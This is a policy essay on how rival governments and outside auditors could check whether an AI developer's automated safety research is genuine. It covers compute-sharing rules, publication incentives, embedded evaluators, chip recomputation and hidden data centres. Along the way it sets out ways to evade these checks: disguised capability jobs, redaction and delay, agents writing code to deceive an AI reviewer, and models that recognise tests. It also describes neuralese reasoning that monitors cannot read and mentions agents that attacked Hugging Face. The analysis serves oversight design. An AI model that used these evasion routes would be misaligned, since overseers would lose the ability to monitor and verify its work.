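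The nine-month rule most disadvantages whoever has the best research agents. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in AI capability at roughly four to eight months. If the United States adopted the rule and China did not, American laboratories would be doing research with models one to five months behind the best Chinese ones. A government determined to stay ahead would not accept that, so keeping the rule would give Beijing strong evidence that the United States had other priorities. The same disadvantage makes Washington unlikely to adopt the rule alone.

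The AI Futures Project tells Americans who worry about losing to China that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That is sensible advice, but it weakens the signal, because officials in Beijing can read it too. They would have to assume that the rule would last only until it began to erode the American lead.

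## Publishing the research as proof of purpose

The customer minimum limits all research alike, so nobody has to judge what any of it is for. The AI Futures Project would add a second rule, which also avoids that judgement, to keep safety research going. A developer would have to spend a set share of its compute on safety research and publish the work. The group calls this share transparent safety compute and credits the idea to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

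### How the rule would work

The share would start at about 5 percent, low enough that the rule would do little damage even if a company used all of it for capability research. The company would publish the results and code of every job it ran on these chips, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal the design of its models' networks.

A safety researcher who wanted to keep anything else secret would have to appeal to outside auditors, who would decide case by case. The auditors would see complete records of the work and have instructions to make the company publish any capability progress. Because nobody has yet worked out exactly what companies should publish, the AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to try out a share of 5 to 20 percent first. The government would adjust the arrangement until it produced safety results without much capability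 progress, then raise the share to perhaps 25 percent.

Regulators have difficulty telling safety research from capability research. If the company has to publish, an auditor mainly has to check that the work has come out. The company would also have little reason to use these chips for capability research, because it would pay for all the compute and share the benefit with all its competitors.

### What a cheater would gain

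Suppose laboratory A and its four competitors are the same size. A uses 1,000 of its transparent safety chips for a year on a disguised capability project. The project produces a training method that frees 3,000 chips at any laboratory that uses it, until a better method replaces it a year later. The table uses chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| | A keeps the method secret | A publishes it at once |
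|---|---|---|
| Cost to A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Saving for A | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Saving for each competitor | 0 | 3,000 |
| A's net gain | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A's net gain minus a competitor's | 2,000 | −1,000 |

If A publishes, its lead of 2,000 chip-years becomes a deficit of 1,000. If A cares only about its position, it will skip the project and hope that one of the other four does it.

But A's own net gain is the same in both columns, so a laboratory that mainly wants more capable models, whoever else has them, would still run the project. Suppose A counts each chip-year that a typical competitor gains as a loss of w chip-years to itself. The published project is then worthwhile to A if 2,000 − 3,000w is above zero, which means w must be below two thirds. The deterrent therefore works best on companies that compete fiercely for the same customers.

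The cost in the first row is also doubtful. The rule requires A to spend these chips on published work in any case, so if A has no interest in safety research, it gives up almost nothing by using them for something else. It then ends up level with its competitors instead of 1,000 behind. For a racing developer, publication therefore removes the reward for cheating without adding a penalty, and even a small remaining advantage would make cheating worthwhile.

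All five laboratories could also do this. If each found a different method of equal value, each would save 15,000 chip-years. None would overtake the others, but all would move faster, which would defeat a rule intended to slow the field. The public could at least see this happening. The AI Futures Project expects publication to make flagrant violations easy to notice.

Honest safety research has a milder version of the same problem. The group assumes that the 25 percent share for safety adds the equivalent of 5 percent to capability research, so its plan has the same effect on capability research as a customer minimum of 90 percent with no safety requirement. But if companies publish their safety research, each can also use the capability by-products of its competitors' work. If three companies of equal size published results that did not overlap, each would gain up to 15 percent instead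 of 5, and the equivalent customer minimum could fall to 80 percent.

### Where the deterrent fails

Sometimes only the richest laboratory can use a finding. If A's method saves compute only in training runs of more than 50,000 chips, and only A can afford such runs, competitors save nothing by reading the paper and A keeps its lead of 2,000 chip-years. A large laboratory that wanted to cheat would look for such methods.

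Delaying publication has a similar effect. While A has the method to itself, it gains 250 chip-years a month on each competitor, so a four-month delay makes up for all the compute the project used. If the rule let companies publish once a quarter, A could recover up to three quarters of that compute. Automated research makes delay even more valuable, because agents can start building on a finding immediately.

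Redactions can hide the part that matters. If competitors can recover only half the saving from the published version, they gain 1,500 chip-years each and A finishes 500 ahead. Small evasions also add up. A two-month delay alone would leave A 500 chip-years behind, and a redaction that hides a fifth of the saving would leave it 400 behind, but the two together would bring it level. If the chips cost A nothing, any one of these evasions would put it ahead.

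Redaction also brings back the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid, because an auditor has to recognise capability progress before making the company publish it. This is a smaller task than sorting the whole program, since the auditor only has to examine what the company asks to hide. But the exception agreed in advance covers model architecture, which could easily include a capability gain.

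The AI Futures Project's default proposal is to publish results and code, but not the agents' working logs. The group considers a stricter version, which would cover all intermediate output, too extreme. Under the default, a company could publish an alignment method and use the private logs of how its agents found it to train better research agents.

Despite these gaps, voluntary publication could make a safety program a much stronger signal to competing laboratories. Without publication, a racing developer that runs a genuine safety program as cover gives up (1 − s) × C, where C is the compute and s the spillover. With publication it gives up (1 − s × k) × C, where k is the share of the by-product's competitive value that it keeps to itself. With 10,000 chips and a spillover of 0.8, the developer gives up 2,000 chips if it doesn't publish and 8,000 if publication cuts k to a quarter. If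 being believed is worth 5,000 chips, the developer gains from running an unpublished program as cover, but publication removes that gain as long as k stays below about 0.63.

### What publication does to the research

The AI Futures Project admits that publication could make safety research less relevant. A company that had to publish everything might keep its production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments to prevent leaks. In the weak-to-strong experiments, for example, Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the gain almost vanished. A strict publication rule would have given Anthropic good reason not to run that test.

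*Position* (2025), a proposal for regulating AI laboratories, suggests another way to give outsiders something realistic to study. Any laboratory that released a leading model would also have to release a small "analog" trained with the same data and objectives. Outside researchers could work on the analog, and the laboratory could apply what they learned to the large model. This would help sincere research, but it would do little to show a rival what the laboratory's own chips were doing.

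Laboratories also have reasons other than racing to keep research secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* lists the time and effort of publishing, the fear that others will misuse a result, and the risk of contaminating data. Contamination matters most for tests. If a company publishes a test for deception, the text can end up in later models' training data, and those models may then recognise the test. But the same article warns of "safety hoarding", in which a laboratory keeps a safety technique to itself for competitive reasons and other companies release models that the technique would have made safer. A rival should therefore treat silence as weak evidence of racing unless a sincere developer would want everyone to use the result.

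The AI Futures Project regards one non-public version as a serious competitor to its own proposal. Auditors would check that the compute went to safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by applying any capability insights to its best models, and adjust the required share accordingly. This would protect secrets and allow more realistic experiments. But a foreign rival would have to trust the auditors both to separate safety from capability research and to measure spillover.

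### When the reader is a rival state

A domestic regulator may not mind if one company learns from another, but a government that publishes its country's research also gives the results to the rival it fears. The exchange may be very uneven. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

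If both countries devoted a quarter of their compute to published safety research, the American quarter would exceed China's total supply. With a spillover of 0.2, American safety research would give China by-products equivalent to a quarter of China's compute, while Chinese research would give the United States by-products equivalent to 1 percent of American compute. The national totals include chips that do no AI research, so the ratio between the two countries is more informative than the amounts.

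Beijing could therefore reasonably take some comfort if Washington published its research, because an American government that only wanted to win would not give its rival so much. Chinese publication would be weaker evidence, because China would gain more from the exchange whether it was racing or not.

A government that really fears accidents has an interest in its rival's safety too. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both sides benefited if neither set off a weapon by accident, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. If a laboratory found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves without permission, a sincere developer would want its rival to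 have it. Refusing to share such a method would be stronger evidence of insincerity than refusing to share a training recipe.

### Which topics rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of safety work in which rival countries might cooperate, and rate each on four risks. The areas are verification (checking claims about AI systems or chips), protocols (agreed procedures, such as standards for reporting incidents), infrastructure (including shared computing centres and software for running tests) and evaluations (methods for testing models).

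| Area | Advances AI capability everywhere | Helps a rival catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other sensitive information | Gives a partner a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
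| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

The researchers rated the areas using their own judgement and concluded that protocols and verification are easier to cooperate on than the other two. Protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. But verification research can reveal details of a partner's hardware, and a partner could secretly build in a way to fake compliance. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for finding flaws, would make such tampering easier to discover.

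Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now put the instruction in their models' system prompts. Tests for biological or cyber weapons can also require specialist knowledge that a government would not want to share. Infrastructure is useful for almost anything, so a partner could tamper with a shared cluster or run harmful work on it.

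None of the four areas covers new methods for training models to behave well, which the alignment agents in Anthropic's August experiment were developing. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as an example of safety research that also improves performance, but they do not rate such training methods as an area for cooperation. Protocols and verification tools are the safest research to share, but a country could publish all of them without revealing much about what its alignment agents were doing. Publishing them would therefore give a rival only weak evidence about the program it suspects.

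### Shared research in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project would make publication compulsory only for safety research as long as the United States acts alone, because publishing all American research would give away too much. The group notes that the loss would be smaller if Chinese companies were going to steal the secrets anyway. Under an agreement with China, it recommends publishing almost everything.

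*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do and is not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Companies in both countries continue their own research in data centres that both governments audit.

A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, calls the recommended system "total research transparency". The public can read nearly all algorithms, code and documentation. Model weights, some training data and a few other items stay in a database that no human can view directly. Anyone can buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on models still in training. To prevent theft of the weights, the centres can send out only about one megabyte a second, and a public database keeps a copy of everything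 they send. At that rate, a model with 10 terabytes of weights would take nearly four months to leak, even if nothing else used the connection.

The supplement compares this system with three others and estimates how much progress in algorithms would leak under each one that allows new training.

| System | What leaves the research sites | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
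| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both sides, finished models, and staff going home | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only, with researchers and auditors living on site | 14% |
| Halt | No large-scale research takes place | Not applicable |

The group calls the estimates very rough and admits that it lacks security expertise. If the estimates are roughly right, the gap between publishing almost everything and publishing only filtered reports is smaller than it seems, because researchers remember what they learned at work. To keep the research secret, they would have to stay on site.

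The group still prefers publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects. It also expects publication to weaken the race for better algorithms. For example, each company now has a reason to investigate "neuralese", a hypothetical way for models to reason in internal numbers that people cannot read, in case a competitor does so first. With total transparency, a company that developed neuralese would make its models harder to monitor, and its competitors would immediately share any advantage. If companies published only filtered reports, they would again have a reason to pursue neuralese, and a company that developed it might also try to persuade its government that it was safer than it sounded.

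*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR staff member who worked on a report about the risks at four AI companies, argues that auditors' reports are a poor substitute for public research. METR's questions had to have an obvious link to the risk that a model might act against its developer's wishes, so it could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss them. All four companies stated that they did not use neuralese, and readers have to trust them. If the research were public, outsiders could follow up on a surprising detail without knowing in advance what to ask.

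But the same writer expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Total transparency would force powerful companies to give up very valuable secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China. The supplement predicts that leading companies and many American officials will oppose total transparency. It also warns of "safety theater", in which companies avoid research on their models' misbehaviour because they would have to publish the embarrassing results.

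China has more reason to accept. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues that an enforced tie would suit China because China is behind. This makes a Chinese signature more likely but less informative, since a government that was racing and expected to lose would sign too.

Publication also can't settle what a piece of research means, because a rival state could agree with a company on every fact about a project and still consider it a threat rather than a product. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from small amounts of data. Everyone sees the result, and an urgent argument begins over whether to let the work continue. A critical essay, also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan offers no procedure for resolving such disputes short of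 the two sides destroying each other's computing capacity.

### Milder ways of sharing

A developer could give its results to an international body instead of publishing them. Some groundwork exists. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in 2024, and a United Nations advisory body recommended a permanent scientific panel. National AI safety institutes have also run a pilot testing exercise together. But these bodies mostly review existing knowledge or test models. Submitting research to one of them confidentially would let a sincere developer keep its commercial secrets, but it would also let a racing developer keep its advantage. The deterrent would then depend on whether the body's staff could recognise capability research.

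Donating compute comes closer to solving the incentive problem. The AI Futures Project would let a company meet its safety requirement by giving the compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety. A company that hands over 5,000 chips cannot use them to race, and the auditor only has to check who controls them. A racing developer could still set up a friendly nonprofit or choose one whose results it expected to use. Outside researchers may lack access to the newest models, though small analog models would help. A foreign government would find a donation to researchers from several countries more convincing than one to a nonprofit near the laboratory.

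A joint project would let rivals see the work as it happened. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an international research cluster that would also test ways to verify how chips are used. Each partner could watch for misuse of the shared machines, so they expect any secret advantage to be limited. Large joint projects can be slow, however. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that brings rival powers together, was nine years behind schedule when the paper appeared.

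Existing cooperation between the United States and China is much more modest. American and Chinese academics write many AI papers together, and China has been the largest foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017. Most American safety papers, however, have no foreign co-authors. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, says it has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and that the two sides have produced three reports on terminology.

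The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that "bridge powers", or middle-sized countries, develop advanced AI together in a joint project. The United States and China would not be working with each other, so neither would be helping a rival it fears, but the project would also give neither of them evidence about the other's program.

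## Inspecting the program without taking its secrets

A developer that refuses to publish its research can still let inspectors look at it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the political scientists who compared 24 technologies, explain why states have accepted inspectors for some weapons and refused them for others. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating (the detection problem) without learning enough to harm the country they visit (the disclosure problem).

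Detection depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour, so it is easy to tell apart from a cargo ship. How much an inspection discloses depends on integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Nuclear technology has a few important uses in isolated plants, so an inspector who tours a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector in a drone factory could learn the weak points of many military drones, or the design of a valuable commercial power system.

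| | Few uses | Many uses in the armed forces or the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States relied on their own intelligence or on restricted visits |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreement possible where states accepted intrusive inspection | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements |

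The cases add up to 29 because some technologies changed over time. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for years because nobody could check whether it was complying.

Space technology moved into the dead zone within a decade. In the 1960s American analysts were confident they could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the 1970s engineers were building spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or wreck it, and armies and companies were coming to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon,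 but could not find an acceptable way for Moscow to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures from inspection could "create an unacceptable risk". Yet in 1987 the same two governments agreed to intrusive inspections of their intermediate-range missiles, so hostility alone can't explain why the anti-satellite talks failed.

### Where automated AI research falls

An observer checking a safety claim must tell safety research from capability research. Vaynman and Volpe judge how distinguishable two uses of a technology are by four features: physical traces, the path of development, patterns of deployment and the speed of conversion. By all four, safety and capability uses of automated AI research are hard to tell apart. An alignment job looks like a capability job from outside, shares the same code and buildings, and can be turned into a capability job as soon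 as somebody rewrites the agents' instructions.

Integration is also high, because the same chips and models serve customers, write software and search for vulnerabilities, and an agent costs a few dollars an hour to run. An inspector who reads enough code to judge its purpose also sees the methods behind the company's products.

If this placement is right, anyone who inspects such a program should run into both problems at once. METR did at Anthropic in October. Much of its evidence was ambiguous, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, but METR could still give a rough answer.

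There are reasons to doubt that the dead zone is permanent. AI was not among the 24 technologies, because the study left out those that only enhance other weapons. The study does forecast that limits on military AI will fail for the same reasons, but it extrapolates from five cases that it classified itself. Some of the failures may also have had other causes.

The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and demanded inspections of Soviet military and civilian launch sites, since both programs used the same rockets and pads. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in hardened silos and launched its space missions on larger rockets from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the first limits on these missiles followed.

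An AI developer could deliberately separate its safety research from its capability work to make inspection easier. Missile silos also made arms control easier, though they were built for other reasons. The developer could run its safety research in a separate building, on older models, with no connection to the clusters where it trains new ones. Capability work would then be harder to hide there, and an inspector would learn less about the rest of the company. The drawback, which a strict publication rule shares, is that the research moves further from the systems it is supposed to make safe.

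Negotiators can also narrow what they forbid. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons but leaves civilian enrichment legal under inspection, although the same plant can serve either purpose. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would use their visits for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. An honest AI developer with a frightened rival has a similar interest in being inspected.

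### Seven ways of looking inside

The most detailed list of inspection methods for AI research comes from Scher, who works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to enforce a ban on some kinds of research as part of an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. He deliberately leaves open which research to ban. Seven of the mechanisms bear directly on a program's purpose.

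| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | Weakness or condition that Scher notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering research plans | Plans, before work starts | Approval or an objection | Reviewers struggle to predict what research will lead to |
| Auditors in the laboratory | Daily observation by full-time outside staff | A judgement on compliance | Harder to introduce than a duty to keep records |
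| Code review by an AI | Code, experiment logs and research documents | Only the findings that bear on compliance | Inspectors must know that the review always happens and that nobody can trick the AI |
| Signed staff statements | Signatures from, say, five employees in different divisions | A formal assurance | Ineffective against a highly competent cheat |
| Whistleblowers | Reports through protected channels | A lead to investigate | Works best with strong incentives |
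| Interviews | Conversations with researchers and officials | Testimony | Needs a guard against misconduct, perhaps an observer from the researcher's own country |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | The developer's models | Scores above what the inputs should produce | Nobody can predict the right score, and some models recognise a test |

Registration would give inspectors what the judges had in the whaling case, a plan to compare with the work done. It would also remove an excuse, because unregistered capability work would mean that either the reviewers had misclassified a plan or somebody had gone around them. But the August alignment agents chose each experiment after seeing the last result, so no plan could have listed their experiments. The laboratory could instead register the agents' briefing, including the fault, benchmarks, rules and budget. One briefing covers dozens of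 attempts, and an inspector could later check that the agents had received that text and no other.

The weakness Scher concedes is serious for alignment research, because a review board in 2017 could hardly have predicted what learning from human feedback would become.

Code review by an AI goes furthest towards solving the disclosure problem, because the reviewer can read everything while disclosing almost none of it. It might examine a training job and its data, then report only whether the job fits the registered purpose. Outsiders would learn more from this than from a job record. In the sycophancy and coding examples, the data and benchmarks revealed the purpose, and an AI reviewer would see both.

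The reviewer would still make mistakes, and each honest job it wrongly flagged would expose work the laboratory wanted to protect. Suppose a laboratory submits 10,000 honest safety jobs and 100 disguised capability jobs in a week, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the disguised jobs but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest ones. It flags 190 jobs, 100 of them honest, and human inspectors have to open them all to tell which are which. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest jobs, the inspectors have to open 590, 500 of them honest. The 5 percent rate may be more realistic because the two kinds of job are so alike.

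The two sides would also have to agree on the reviewer's questions in advance. A single yes or no reveals little, but an inspector free to choose the questions could ask whether the code uses each of a hundred known techniques and work out the company's recipe from the answers. Scher points out elsewhere that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge.

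Choosing whose model does the review is just as difficult. A laboratory would not let a rival government's model read all its code, and the rival would not trust a model that the laboratory had trained. Both sides might accept an open model that they had each examined, running on a machine that they guard together. But that model would probably be weaker than the laboratory's own agents, which could write code to deceive it.

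Inspectors can test for unexplained gains without seeing the code, by checking whether the developer's models have improved more than the declared work can explain. For a safety program, though, the expected gain is disputed, because nobody knows how much safety research also improves capabilities, and a racing developer can claim that its own research improves them a lot. Scher treats a surprising score as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and adds that the method can't work when the developer keeps a model entirely secret.

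### People who know what the program is for

The people inside a program are the most direct evidence of its intent, because managers know why they started it and researchers can often tell when its purpose has changed. Scher rates whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work as probably the best ways of finding covert projects. One precedent is the American financial regulator's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For foreign researchers, Scher suggests offering asylum to their families as well. The Soviet germ program withstood decades of Western suspicion until the director of one institute defected.

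Automation weakens this kind of evidence. Suppose each person who knows about a disguised program has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent with 100 insiders, but 18 percent with ten. A laboratory that directs thousands of agents through a handful of staff has few people who could report a disguised program.

Automation also helps inspectors because agents leave transcripts. A transcript of an agent's reasoning about what to try next is richer evidence than most interviews. Scher expects governments to face fewer legal and ethical objections to monitoring AI systems closely than to monitoring people. But the developer holds the transcripts and writes the agents' instructions.

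Signed statements have a precedent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that makes chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their company's accounts every quarter, with criminal penalties for lying. A foreign rival would gain little from such statements unless it believed that the signers' government would prosecute false ones. Even honest statements could be worthless, because engineers who do real alignment research may not know that another team is using their results to train a stronger model.

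Interviews work only if staff feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, employees who read about the dismissals have a reason to be careful, so a rival should expect interviews at any laboratory to reveal less than the staff know.

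### Evaluators with desks in the laboratory

Placing auditors inside the laboratory is the only mechanism on the list that companies have begun to try at scale. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. On 12 September 2026, Amodei similarly committed Anthropic to placing independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of that month, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside auditors or evaluators.

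Outside testers need to work inside AI companies for reasons beyond trust, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught them. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test those from outside.

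In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The company says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

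Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits to evaluators. Excluding architecture matters most here, because a program could make models more capable by changing it. The publication rule that the AI Futures Project proposes would also exempt architecture, so those changes could stay hidden from both readers and evaluators.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights than METR, the only one in the highest of three tiers the company is setting up. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish, while those in the middle see more and can publish subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business,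 Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. By that standard, a rival should give Accenture's verdict little weight.

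OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate task.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test its monitoring | One agreed run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
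| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms differ from Altman's pledge. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves who is on the assessment teams and chooses which staff they can speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors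 can ask to meet staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a middle view in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He considers the four evaluators credible choices and the work valuable, and he thinks the program plausibly meets the White House Accord but not Altman's promise of employee-level access. His assessment seems fair, and it also shows how a rival can use a specific pledge. Altman named a standard, outsiders compared the program's terms with it, and the shortfall was public within two weeks.

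Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, its evaluators can't publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If a researcher told them that the alignment team's chips now served a capability project, OpenAI could decline to confirm this. Apollo Research could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing but not what the researcher had said, and a racing developer would have more to withhold. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

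These evaluators examine whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice, but none has the task of checking whether a safety program is really doing safety research. METR's team at Anthropic could probably check this if asked, since it sees the internal systems. A small, useful addition to its mandate would be to draw a random sample of the jobs that the company counts as safety research in a given week and report what share of them fits the label.

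Such a report could be most useful to competing laboratories. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has some reason to think METR would hold the other to the same standard. But anyone who has seen both companies' methods is also a risk to both, which is why OpenAI's rules include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A foreign government such as China's has much less reason to accept the result, because the companies chose the evaluators without its involvement. Letting each government nominate some of the inspectors would be more convincing but far harder to agree on.

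Staff numbers limit what any inspector can check. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. An inspectorate for a program of 3,000 agents would have the same problem every day, and would have to trust its own agents' analysis of the laboratory's agents.

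### What a chip can prove

Inspectors could instead check the chips to learn narrow facts, such as whether a group of chips is doing only inference, without reading any research. When thousands of chips train one large model together, they must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that answer customers' questions exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore install network equipment that limits traffic between small groups of chips. The developer could serve customers as usual but could not use the whole cluster for a large training run.

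This would not stop automated research. Research agents run on inference, so 3,000 agents working on a stronger model would pass the check. The August alignment agents' training jobs would also pass, since each ran on a single chip and needed no traffic between chips. Scher proposes running classifiers on the content of inference, including prompts, outputs and the agents' use of tools. Many companies already use such classifiers to catch misuse. He expects that adding AI research to the forbidden uses will be easy, but that proving to outsiders that the classifiers cover everything will be hard.

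Another provable fact is that approved code ran on certain data. The usual method is to recompute a sample, which works in these steps:

1. For each job, the developer gives the inspectors hashes of the code, the starting weights, the data and the result.
2. Afterwards the inspectors choose some jobs at random.
3. The developer delivers the actual files for those jobs to a jointly trusted data centre, a small facility whose machines both sides have examined and both sides guard.
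4. The facility checks the files against the hashes, runs the job again and compares the result with the one the developer declared.
5. Only the verdict, match or no match, leaves the building. The facility then erases the files.

The sample can be small. If a share f of the declared jobs is false and the inspectors rerun n of them, the chance of missing every false one is (1 − f)ⁿ. If 1 percent are false, 300 reruns have about a 5 percent chance of missing them all. The August agents' jobs took about half an hour each on one chip, so 300 reruns of similar jobs would take about 150 chip-hours, or less than a day on eight chips. If only one job in a thousand is false, the inspectors need about 3,000 reruns for the same chance of catching at least one.

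The method has gaps. Two chips that run the same job can produce slightly different results because of rounding, so the facility has to accept near matches, and a clever cheat might hide something within the allowed difference. A rerun also checks only declared jobs. If a chip was busy for an hour and the declared job takes half an hour, inspectors need to account for the other half hour, which requires an independent record of the chip's workload. The developer could also declare an inefficient version of a job, run a faster one that gives the same result, and use the time saved for undeclared work.

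Even when recomputation reproduces the weights exactly, it proves only that this code turned this data into these weights. The script from the sycophancy job could equally teach programming, so approving the code alone proves nothing about the job's purpose. A person or an AI also has to read the data and the benchmarks and judge what they are for. Recomputation is still useful because it stops the developer from showing the reviewer one job and running another.

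Governments could not use these tools yet. In a June 2026 survey of the field, Scher listed whistleblowers, interviews and staff statements among the measures that would be straightforward to introduce, but singled out checks on chip use as needing significant research first. Restricting chips to approved models would resemble copy-protection software for films and music, which has a poor record. Designers of chip checks would also face better-funded opponents than film studios did.

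### Data centres that nobody declared

All of these checks, apart from whistleblowers and some interviews, work only at sites that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. They are hard to find partly because research needs little hardware. In a 2025 study by Peter Barnett that Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The corresponding figure for total computation is around 10²¹ operations. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so eight of them would need about a day and a half at full speed, and several days at a realistic speed.

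Eight H100s are more than an ordinary household owns, but they fit in a single server that draws about as much power as a few electric kettles. Satellites and power lines can reveal a large data centre, but not a cluster this small. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world, though he did not study the detection problem in depth.

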